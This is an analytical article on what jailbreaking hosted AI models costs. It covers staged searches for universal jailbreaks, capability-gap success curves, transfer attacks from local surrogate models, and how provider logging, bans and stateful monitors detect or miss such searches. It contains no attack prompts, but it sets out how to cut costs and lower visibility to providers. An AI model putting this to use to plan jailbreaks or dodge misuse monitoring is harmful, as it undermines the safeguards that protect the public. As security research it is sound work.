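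The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The researchers avoided most of these by testing in three stages:

1. Every candidate faced eight requests in each domain and advanced in a domain if it worked on at least half of them.
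2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and again had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining candidates faced all 72 requests, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

The first stage took 60,000 attempts per model, and only the few candidates that passed it led to further spending.

From the results, the researchers estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. In outline, the estimate is

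cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

The imagined attacker works through the candidates in random order. Each one gets eight attempts as a cheap screen, and those that succeed at least four times go on to a full test. The full test takes 103 attempts, enough to be fairly sure that a candidate clears the 75% bar. The eight attempts from the screen count towards the 103, so if a share *p* of candidates passes the screen, the average number of attempts per candidate is

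8 + 95*p*.

The number of candidates tried depends on how common universal jailbreaks are. The researchers also raise the estimate when successful candidates resemble one another, because ten variations on one trick give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different tricks.

The next table shows the estimates for the two weaker models and what an attacker would pay to run the full test on every candidate, without screening them first.

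| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The cost estimates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which yielded no universal jailbreaks, are "over $14,200" in every domain. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded none.

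Screening out bad candidates early cuts the cost by a factor of roughly 5 to 11 and needs no special hardware. A screen of three attempts would lower the median cost further, to $122 for Grok 4.5 and $285 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 30 attempts, the screen itself becomes a major expense, and the medians rise to $323 and $979.

The absolute cost depends heavily on how certain the attacker wants to be. When Timm and colleagues varied the precision of the full test, its length ranged from 21 to 441 attempts, and the estimated cost rose roughly in proportion. The models ranked the same under every setting they tried. An attacker who wants only a few answers could skip the full test and use any candidate that passes the screen.

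### Two prices for the same jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which announced the results on 29 July 2026, gives lower average prices of $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 in the cyber domain alone. Each average is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Many of those jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, and an attacker who needs only one cannot buy it at the average price of a bulk search, so the estimates of $102 to $206 are a better guide to what a single attacker would spend.

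The $58 is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The announcement also describes it as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. This overstates the result, since neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The averages still give a rough cost per attempt. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, or about $3,650 in total. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts (1,000 candidates on 40 requests each), so an attempt cost at most about 9 cents. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 jailbreaks at an average of $278 each cost about $5,000 in total, or at most 12.5 cents per attempt.

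Those are plausible prices for models that reason at length before answering. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $25 per million output tokens in January 2026, so 10 cents bought 4,000 tokens. The earlier price table lists $30 because it also includes a million prompt tokens.

### What the $14,200 bound means

If a search finds no jailbreaks, we cannot calculate what finding one costs, but we can estimate how common they could be at most. Timm and colleagues use the statistical "rule of three". If none of *n* independent tries succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, then at that confidence level fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are universal jailbreaks, and an attacker would have to try more than about 333 on average to find one. Pricing a search of this kind gives the bound of $14,200.

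The researchers express this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. But the bound applies to the average attacker, and a lucky one could spend far less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. The 95% figure is also somewhat optimistic because the candidates all draw on the same 67 building blocks, so they aren't independent.

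The bound reflects how far the researchers searched. It is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biology results of the two weaker models, so it doesn't show which of the unbroken models is stronger. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or these combinations may have no universal jailbreak.

In biology, the automated judge's errors may have hidden some successful candidates. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in that domain. At that rate, a candidate that worked every time would score 67% on average, below the 75% bar. The miss rate probably differs between candidates, and some can clear the bar, since the older Grok 4.3 yielded ten universal jailbreaks in biology under expert guidance. Still, the absence of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the table. This doubt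 applies much less to the Anthropic and OpenAI models, because people checked 200 answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no jailbreaks.

All the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has the researchers' toolkit. The individual tricks are mostly public, and according to the announcement, some take about fifteen minutes to find. But providers patch prompts that circulate widely, so the team rewrote most of the tricks before using them. It also built the test requests, the scoring guides for each request, and the software that combines the tricks. An attacker starting from nothing would have to do much of this work, which the estimates leave out, so Timm and colleagues present the figures as a comparison of difficulty and not as an absolute price. The estimates also leave out the risk of detection.

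The opposite error, overstating the cost of a jailbreak, could be larger. The researchers left out adaptive methods such as iterative rewriting, which they note can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed prompts tend to stop making progress. Cognitive Revolution reports that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The $14,200 bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore applies to one cheap search method, and an adaptive attack might succeed for less.

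The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, covers some models released since July, but it reports success rates instead of dollars. These rates are the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. In November 2026, the rate was 5.7% for chemical and 6.2% for biological requests on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical requests on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a successful chemical request would take about 18 attempts on average on the Google model and 71 on the OpenAI model. At an assumed 10 cents per attempt, that is roughly $2 and $7.

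These amounts are not comparable with the $102 to $581 above because each pays for a single break rather than a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan also takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions, so skilled people have already found good candidates.

### What a home computer saves

The cost estimate for hosted models has no term for generating candidates. For the random search this is reasonable, since a simple program can combine fixed building blocks without running a language model at all. To see how much difference local hardware makes when a model does write the candidates, suppose that:

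- each attempt on the target costs 10 cents,
- 5% of candidates pass the eight-attempt screen,
- one candidate in 100 is a universal jailbreak, and
- each candidate is 500 tokens long.

The attacker then makes 8 + 95 × 0.05 = 12.75 attempts per candidate and tries 100 candidates on average, for a total of 1,275 attempts. Suppose also that judging an answer means reading 6,000 tokens (three scores, each from a text of about 2,000 tokens), and that a hosted judge costs 50 cents per million tokens. The next table compares hosted models with an attacker's own card at 3.3 cents per million tokens. It uses the price of Claude Opus 4.5 for the hosted generator, which exaggerates the saving because that model is expensive.

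| Expense | Hosted generator and judge | Own card |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 100 candidates | $1.25 | $0.002 |
| 1,275 attempts on the target | $127.50 | $127.50 |
| Judging 1,275 answers | $3.83 | $0.25 |
| Total | $132.58 | $127.75 |

Writing candidates is about 760 times cheaper on the home computer, but the whole search is only 4% cheaper. If GPT-5 nano were the hosted generator, writing the candidates would cost 2 cents, and nearly all of the saving would come from the judge.

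An iterative attack uses its attacker model more heavily, but running that model at home still saves little. PAIR makes up to 90 attempts on a request, which would cost $9 at 10 cents each. If the attacker model writes 500 tokens per attempt, its output for all 90 costs about $1.13 at the Opus price, 2 cents at the GPT-5 nano price and 0.15 cents at home. The saving is at most about 11% of the total cost of generation and attempts, assuming the hosted model would not refuse to write jailbreaks.

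Local generation saves a larger share of the cost when the target is cheap. If an attempt cost a tenth of a cent, as it might on a small hosted model with short answers, 90 attempts would cost 9 cents, and even GPT-5 nano would account for about a sixth of the total bill. But the whole attack would cost about 11 cents, so local generation would save only about 2 cents, and few attackers would buy a graphics card for that.

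### Why better candidates matter more than free ones

The total cost depends much more on the share of candidates that work. In the example, raising that share from one in 100 to one in 50 would roughly halve the number of attempts and save about $60, over ten times as much as moving generation and judging to a home computer would save.

Cheap local tokens could help if the attacker generates far more candidates than needed and sends only the most promising to the hosted model. Writing 10,000 candidates of 500 tokens would cost about 17 cents at home. Trying each one eight times on a local open-weight model would produce 80,000 answers, or 20 million tokens at 250 tokens per answer. A card running at 1,500 tokens per second could generate them in under four hours for 66 cents, plus the cost of judging them. The same 80,000 attempts on the hosted target would cost $8,000.

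This is the most important saving from local hardware, because it replaces expensive attempts with nearly free ones. It helps only if success on the local model predicts success on the hosted one. If the local test picks candidates no better than chance, the attacker still needs about 1,275 attempts on the hosted model.

The quality of the candidates can matter a lot. The expert red-teamer tried half as many candidates as random search but found about 6 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 13 times as many for Gemini 3.1 Pro (231 against 18). For Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%.

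With candidates that good, little searching is needed, and most of the remaining cost is confirming that a candidate works. An attacker who expects three in four to work needs to test only one or two, and a full test of 103 attempts costs about $10 at 10 cents each. An attacker targeting a particular domain would spend somewhat more, because some of these jailbreaks worked in only one of the five domains. The $10 also excludes the red-teamer's time, which could easily cost more than the attempts it saves.

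The red-teamer discovered the same kinds of weakness as random search. Timm and colleagues found that expert and random candidates tended to succeed on the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's advantage was mainly knowing which building blocks to include and which to leave out, while random search kept adding blocks that did nothing or made a candidate worse.

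That knowledge comes from seeing what works on real targets, not from a faster graphics card, and each observation on a hosted model requires an attempt. The knowledge was also not enough to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

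## Can a model on a home machine break a stronger hosted one?

An attacker can use a local model against a hosted one in two ways. The local model can serve as the attacker model, as in PAIR, and rewrite prompts against the hosted target, which takes many paid attempts. It can also serve as a surrogate, where the software develops the prompt against the local model and sends the hosted target only the finished version, which takes very few paid attempts. In both cases, the local model is usually weaker than the hosted one.

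### When the attacker is weaker than the target

Panfilov and colleagues measured how much this weakness matters when the local model writes the prompts. The first version of their study, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The later version covers over 600 and has "trends" instead of "laws" in its title, which suits the evidence better.

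The 22 attackers came from several model families and varied widely in size and ability. They attacked much as a human red-teamer would, by rewording requests in ordinary language. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at a harmful request, and the request counted as a success if any try worked. The targets dated from early 2025 or before, and OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest.

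An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose almost linearly with its capability, measured by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. Against a single target, the success rate followed an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. Attackers much more capable than the target usually succeeded, and success dropped steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

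Success also correlated with high scores in the social science parts of the exam. This makes sense because jailbreaking by rewording is partly persuasion. A small model tuned mainly for mathematics and code may therefore be a worse attacker than you would expect from its overall score.

### The capability gap

To compare attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues put exam scores on a scale that stretches out the top and bottom. The scale is the logit, or log-odds:

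logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. The capability gap is then

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

which is negative when the attacker is weaker. The researchers put the success rate on the same scale and fitted a straight line for each target:

logit(success rate) = kδ + b.

The slope k is how fast success rises as the attacker improves, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

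Suppose the attacker scores 60% on the exam and the target scores 80%. Their logits are 0.41 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.98. The line gives 1.73 × (−0.98) − 0.79 = −2.49, and converting this back to a percentage gives

1 / (1 + e^2.49) ≈ 8%.

The attacker would get a harmful answer to about one request in 13, with up to 25 tries at each.

The next table repeats this for other attackers against the same target. The last column assumes each attempt costs 10 cents, so 25 attempts cost $2.50. These figures are upper limits, because a search can stop as soon as it succeeds.

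| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success | Attempts per harmful answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 4% | $63 |
| 60% | 80% | 8% | $33 |
| 70% | 80% | 15% | $16 |
| 80% | 80% | 31% | $8 |
| 90% | 80% | 65% | $4 |

Moving from a 60% model to a 70% model halves the bill, so it might be worth renting a larger machine to do it.

### How far to trust the curve

The level of the curve is less certain than its shape. The median line gives 31% success when attacker and target have equal ability, but most of the study's separate fits for individual targets have a positive b, which means more than 50%. These results seem inconsistent. If the individual fits are closer to the truth, weak attackers succeed more often than the table shows, and the dollar figures are too high.

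The fits are also poor for the targets that most resemble today's hosted models. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, R² is about 0.3, so the attacker's ability explains only about 30% of the variation in success on the logit scale. The rest comes from other factors, such as how each attacker phrased its requests or noise in the low success rates.

Using the capability gap to predict success assumes that a gain in the target's capability exactly offsets an equal gain in the attacker's. Within each fit only the attacker changes, which gives good evidence that a more capable attacker does better against a given target, but much weaker evidence that the same target would be harder to break if it were more capable. More capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers have usually put more work into safety training, which could partly explain why they are harder to break.

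On the logit scale, going from 90% to 92% on the exam counts as much as going from 50% to 56%. When both models score around 90%, a few badly written questions could therefore noticeably change the gap between them.

### Attacks on newer models

Franco's study of 2026 Anthropic models, which used local open-weight attackers, comes closest to testing the curve on current targets. TAP, the branching variant of PAIR, had success rates of 8.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Claude Fable 5. On the median line, those rates correspond to gaps of about −0.9 and −1.2. An attacker that scored 60% would have such gaps against targets that scored 79% and 84%.

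That is a plausible gap between a local model and a hosted one, but it doesn't confirm the curve, because Franco used a different method, a different number of tries and a stricter judge. The result does show that a weaker local attacker can still get some harmful answers out of a very strong hosted model.

The newer Fable 5.1 fits the curve less well. It is presumably at least as capable as Fable 5, so TAP's success rate should have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose to 8.8%.

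More computation did not help these attacks much. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step of refinement, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third step, there were few new successes. PAIR's successes against Opus 4.8 were a bit more spread out but still came mostly in the first two rounds.

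Some of this decline is unavoidable, because the easy requests drop out early and leave the hard ones. Still, letting a weak attacker model run all night is a poor way to make up for its weakness, because it achieves most of what it can on a request in the first few tries.

### Is the target's ability what protects it?

People who test models for jailbreaks professionally doubt that general ability protects a model much. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) recalls an early hope that smarter models would understand the situation well enough to refuse harmful requests. He says the institute has not seen evidence that such understanding is the main reason models have become harder to jailbreak.

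Part of his evidence comes from a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked a range of models. Models that scored higher on the GPQA science questions resisted slightly better, but R² was only 0.097, so capability explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

The institute's experts needed around five hours to find a jailbreak for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse on one model, and around ten minutes for other harmful requests. Intelligence can't explain this thirtyfold difference, because the model was the same. Davies attributes it to the developer's investment in protecting that one subject with separate classifiers and extra training. Attack times also varied across the latest models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

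These findings seem to conflict with the steep curve of Panfilov and colleagues, possibly because the attackers were different. Skilled people may be so far ahead of the targets at this task that they are on the flat upper part of the curve, where a somewhat smarter target makes little difference. A weak local model is on the steep part. The curve may also reflect the additional safety work done on more capable targets, rather than their ability. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and separating them would require training models that differ in ability but not in safety training.

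Panfilov and colleagues infer that attackers of fixed ability, such as humans, may become ineffective against future models. The institute's record only partly supports this. Its experts took much longer to break a newer model, but they had broken every model they tested.

### Attackers trained for the job

A good attacker needs more than general ability. In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a 2026 Latent Space interview with Gray Swan co-founders Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, Kolter says that frontier models are very bad at automated red-teaming because they often refuse to do it. He adds that models need special training to get better at it, and that being bigger is not enough.

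An attacker can remove a local model's refusals, and this advantage may matter more than the saving on tokens.

Kolter's second point and the finding by Panfilov and colleagues that ability predicted success quite well can both hold, because Panfilov and colleagues compared general-purpose models, none of which had the sort of training that Kolter means. A specialised attacker could do much better than its exam score implies. On the curve, special training would raise b without changing the gap.

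Gray Swan has trained a family of such models, called Shade. Kolter says Shade was quite a bit better than human red-teamers at breaking models in a recent competition. Fredrikson says more narrowly that Shade finds more breaks than humans in a fixed time on a specific set of tasks, and he does not think it has reached superhuman red-teaming in general. He also says it still finds ways to break the models that leading developers send to Gray Swan. Both men have a commercial interest in Shade looking effective, though Fredrikson's caveat goes against his.

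A home attacker could run a similar specialised model as easily as any other model of its size, but training one is difficult. Kolter says that this takes lots of data from people who are good at red-teaming, and Gray Swan gets such data from a community of around 15,000 people who compete for prizes. A lone attacker has no such supply and would have to use up an attempt on the hosted target for each new example. If someone published a small specialised model, however, anyone who downloaded it could skip the training.

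### Searching on a surrogate

The second way of using a local model avoids most of the paid attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested it by running gradient search on an open-weight surrogate and trying the resulting strings on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B is also open-weight, but they treated it as a stand-in for a hosted model and did not search on it directly.

After ten steps of search, the strings had succeeded on 15% of the requests in HarmBench and 6% of those in JailbreakBench, a second set of 100 requests. The success rate rose quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the limit depends on the quality of the strings and the robustness of the target, and that more computation would not raise it.

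The paper names Tulu3-8B-DPO as the surrogate in its description of the models, but Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has one-sixteenth as many parameters, in its results. Gradient search succeeded on 99% of HarmBench requests against Qwen but only 52% against Tulu. If only strings that worked on the surrogate could work on the target, the 15% means that about 15% of those strings carried over if the surrogate was Qwen, or about 29% if it was Tulu.

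The computation figures suggest that the search ran on the small Qwen model. The paper reports that the transfer attack gained 0.0049 in success rate per TFLOP, so reaching 15% success took about 30 TFLOPs per request. A search on the 8-billion-parameter Tulu would have taken hundreds.

A surrogate that weak may also explain the plateau. In the paper's other runs, each search stops at its first success, which takes about one step for half the requests on the small Qwen model. If the transfer runs followed the same rule, most searches ended almost immediately, and later steps had few strings left to improve. Surrogate attacks might exceed the 15% if the search continued past the first success or used a surrogate with stronger refusals. The rate could also be lower against a real hosted target, which could resist much better than an 8-billion-parameter model with no filters.

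Transfer can be cheap even when few prompts work. If each finished prompt is tried once for 10 cents and 15% of them work, a harmful answer costs about 67 cents in fees. In the earlier example, a harmful answer cost up to $33 with an attacker model that had a 60% exam score. At one attempt per prompt, transfer would match that price even if only one prompt in 330 worked.

The attacker can't choose which requests succeed. At a transfer rate of 15%, the attacker gets answers to 15% of the requests, and if the plateau is real, more searching on the same surrogate won't get the rest. That might be enough for someone who wants any harmful output, for instance to embarrass the provider, but it is of little use to someone who needs the answer to one particular question or to every question in a series.

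The successful attacks were concentrated in cybercrime and misinformation on HarmBench, and in expert advice and disinformation on JailbreakBench. The two benchmarks define their categories differently, so this may reflect the choice of requests as much as any weakness in the target model.

### Which jailbreaks carry over

Fredrikson gives a more alarming account in *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode. He describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". CyberScoop's summary of the interview doesn't include model names, dates or success rates.

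He may well have meant older work. Fredrikson and Kolter co-authored the 2023 gradient-search paper by Zou and colleagues, which closely matches his description. If he meant that paper, the account is true but provides little evidence about current hosted models.

Timm and colleagues provide some more recent evidence on transfer, although they did not set out to study it. They tried the same candidates on each model, under what *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes as identical conditions. Of the expert red-teamer's 500 candidates, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have worked on both.

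Jailbreaks thus transferred readily between two poorly defended models from different companies, but not at all to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The sources and targets were all hosted models, so this doesn't directly test jailbreaks developed on a home machine. But if a jailbreak that reliably breaks Grok 4.5 fails on Fable 5, there is little reason to expect one that breaks a small model on a gaming card to work.

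This affects the plan to screen candidates on a local model before paying for attempts on the target. When a surrogate complies with almost everything, as the small Qwen model did, nearly every candidate passes, and the attacker learns almost nothing about which ones to send. A more robust surrogate would reject more candidates, but not necessarily the ones the target would reject. The results for Grok and Fable suggest that two models can differ completely in which candidates they reject.

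An attacker could test a surrogate for about $10 by sending the target 50 candidates that passed the surrogate's screen and 50 that failed it, at 10 cents each. If the first group did no better than the second, the screen would be worthless. But on a target as strong as Fable 5, both groups might fail entirely, and the attacker would learn nothing about the surrogate.

### Better local models, better targets

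As local models improve, a hosted model that stays the same probably becomes easier to break. Panfilov and colleagues warn that increasingly capable open models raise the risk for existing systems. The median line of their curve predicts 31% success when local attackers match the target's capability, and 72% when they are a full unit ahead on the logit scale.

How often a home model can break the newest hosted models depends on whether the gap between their scores narrows. In the earlier example, an attacker that scored 60% had an 8% success rate against a target that scored 80%. If the attacker improves to 70% and the target doesn't change, the success rate nearly doubles, to 15%. But if the provider meanwhile replaces the target with one that scores 86%, the rate falls back to 8%.

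A local model's success rate depends on how far it lags behind frontier models and how fast those models improve. Suppose frontier models gain one unit on the logit scale each year, a round number chosen for illustration. A local model that trails by 12 months then has a gap of −1 and succeeds on about 7% of requests. With a six-month lag, it succeeds on 16%. One of the largest open-weight models, running on a rented server with a four-month lag, would reach 20%.

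Faster progress at the frontier would make things harder for the home attacker if the lag in months stayed the same. If frontier models gained two units a year instead of one, a six-month lag would mean a gap of −1 instead of −0.5, and the success rate would fall from 16% to 7%. This strange result holds only if the target's ability protects it, which is the weakest part of the curve.

The curve also describes models without the classifiers that now protect some of them. With a classifier in place, a prompt that would otherwise jailbreak the target can still be blocked. The attacker with a 15% success rate spends up to $16 per harmful answer. If a classifier stopped nine out of ten of its successes, the rate would drop to 1.5% and the cost would rise to about $165. The attacker would need a much better model to compensate, and that model might not be any better at getting past the classifier.

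*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes an automated search that got past the classifiers Anthropic had deployed. The search ran against those classifiers directly rather than a local copy, so the attacker would still have had to send the queries even with a faster graphics card.

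## What can a provider no longer see when the search runs on someone else's machine?

When someone sends a prompt to a hosted model, the provider receives the full text, the time and the account it came from. A jailbreak search that runs partly on a home computer leaves fewer of these records, and how many fewer depends on which parts of the search run locally.

### What a provider can see and do

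The provider of a hosted model can log prompts and answers, notice an account whose requests the model keeps refusing, and link it to other accounts with the same payment details or network address. It can ban them all, warn other companies or the police, and withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, which outlines this work, also includes identifying who is behind the accounts where the evidence allows.

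Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, about twice the 690,000 it banned in the previous six months, according to its January 2026 transparency figures. These totals cover violations of every kind, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, and they don't show how many of the accounts belonged to jailbreakers. Detailed investigations are much rarer than bans. Anthropic had enough information to assess the techniques behind 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI, which counts networks instead of accounts, had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024.

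Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that looks a lot like an automated jailbreak search. An unnamed AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic could describe the experiment in this detail because every test had passed through its servers, but it evidently didn't stop the lab in time.

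Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the North Korean hacking group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check attack code. A jailbreak search would leave the same kind of trail, although APT45 wasn't searching for jailbreaks.

These reports describe only the misuse that providers caught and chose to publish, so they can't tell us what share goes unnoticed.

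### How much a ban achieves

A banned user can come back. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who register and replace accounts automatically.

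An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. One account that Anthropic investigated over a smallpox-related grant application turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, an activist hacker used only stolen API keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, it can require users to prove who they are, and it bans those who don't. These checks aren't foolproof, since Anthropic describes a criminal group that used automation to get past identity verification on exchanges and marketplaces.

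Most of the groups that returned so easily were organisations with staff and money. A ban would probably inconvenience a person with one gaming card more, although the threat reports contain little about such people.

### What disappears with a download

None of these measures works on a model running on someone's own computer. The developer receives no prompts, can't count refusals, and has no account to ban and nothing to report. It can take down the official download, but existing copies keep working. By contrast, when Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, a researcher using it for work on dangerous bird flu strains had to switch to another Anthropic model, and the company could still see the requests.

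An attacker targeting a hosted model, however, can move only part of the search to their own machine. The earlier cost example used a screen of eight attempts and a full test of 103. In that example, an attacker needs 100 candidates and 1,275 attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak. The table shows what the companies involved would see.

| Where the models run | Requests to write candidates, seen by the attacker model's provider | Attempts, seen by the target's provider |
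|---|---|---|
| Attacker model and target both hosted | 100 | 1,275 |
| Attacker model at home, target hosted | 0 | 1,275 |
| Search on a home surrogate, ten finalists sent to the target | 0 | 175 |
| Search on a home surrogate, one finalist sent to the target | 0 | 103 |

The figure of 175 assumes that nine finalists fail the screen, which takes 72 attempts in total, and that the tenth gets the full test of 103 attempts.

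When the attacker model runs locally, no provider sees the prompts being written, but the target's provider still sees every attempt. Running the judge locally as well hides another 1,275 requests that a hosted judge's provider would see, many of them containing the target's harmful output.

The provider loses few requests, but they would have been unusually informative, because a request to write a jailbreak reveals the purpose that a disguised prompt is meant to hide. People can be open with a chatbot they use for work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence campaign whose operators had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that revealed their thinking about security.

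Even when both models are hosted, they may belong to different companies, and then neither company sees the whole attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, for example, but no company can supply such a lead about a model that runs in someone's home.

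### When the target sees only the finalists

In this example, searching on a surrogate cuts the number of attempts the provider can see from 1,275 to 175 or 103, a factor of 7 to 12. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt independently had a one in 1,000 chance of alerting the provider. The provider's chance of noticing the search would then fall from 72% to 16% with 175 attempts, or 10% with 103.

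The reduction disappears if success on the surrogate doesn't transfer to the target, which may well be the case for the strongest models.

The target's provider also sees the jailbreak in use. Someone who wants a single answer and skips the testing might send only one prompt, but someone who uses a universal jailbreak for a long series of questions has to send each one through the provider's servers.

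Some attacks require a very large number of queries that the provider can see. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search whose only feedback is whether a classifier blocked each query. It took 660,000 queries and $330 to get past the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 800,000 queries and $210 to get past the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. Many of the queries were flagged, but the researchers used accounts exempt from bans.

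For an ordinary attacker, the bans could be a much bigger obstacle than the fees. If the provider flagged half of the 660,000 queries and closed each account after 100 flags (both invented numbers), the search would use up 3,300 accounts. A hobbyist wouldn't have that many, though Alibaba's campaign did, according to Anthropic.

### Rented cards and hosted open-weight models

An attacker can also run an open-weight model on rented graphics cards. The rental company knows who paid, which machine they used and for how long, but the prompts go to software the customer installed. There is little public evidence about what else rental companies log or whether they check what customers run. Billing records alone would hardly distinguish a jailbreak search from other work with a language model. They could still help the police identify a suspect afterwards, whereas a search on a home computer would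 leave no such records.

Other companies host open-weight models and sell access through an API. They receive the prompts, so they can choose to log and screen them and to ban customers, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. The model's developer normally sees none of this activity. A customer who loses access at one host can try another or download the weights.

Prompts sent to an intermediary can also reach companies the user didn't expect. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services. It also accuses Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. Anthropic competes with both companies, but it could see the traffic.

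Services on the underground market can also be mislabeled. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial APIs. Its customers may have thought they were avoiding the big providers, but their requests still went to them.

### Finding patterns across requests and accounts

The target's provider still sees the attempts, so it matters how well software can recognise them as parts of one search. Most classifiers assess each request or conversation separately. A stateful monitor also stores earlier requests and checks for groups of similar ones, even across accounts.

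Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested how much the memory adds. Their monitor converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups requests whose numbers are close. Once a group has five members, a second language model reads a sample and decides whether the group looks like an attack. If so, the monitor blocks every later request that falls into the group.

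The researchers tried to get 35 harmful requests past the defence, with up to 9,600 queries per request for a version of PAIR and 250,000 for the method of Davies and colleagues. They counted an attack as successful if the defence let the harmful request through, and they did not check the target's answer.

| | Classifier alone | With stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 80% | 9% |
| Boundary point attack success | 77% | 0% |
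| Harmless requests blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

A provider may still notice a search when it sees fewer of the attempts. With a threshold of five requests, the eight attempts used to screen a single candidate could trigger a review if the monitor recognised them as similar.

A serious drawback of the monitor is that it would block 35,000 out of a million harmless requests, compared with 3,500 for the classifier alone. Attacks the researchers designed to evade the monitor also succeeded up to 100% of the time.

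*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor that this one is based on. It was meant to catch hacking campaigns spread over many accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. The table shows the share of campaigns it caught in simulated traffic and the share of harmless conversations in which it wrongly refused something.

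| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |

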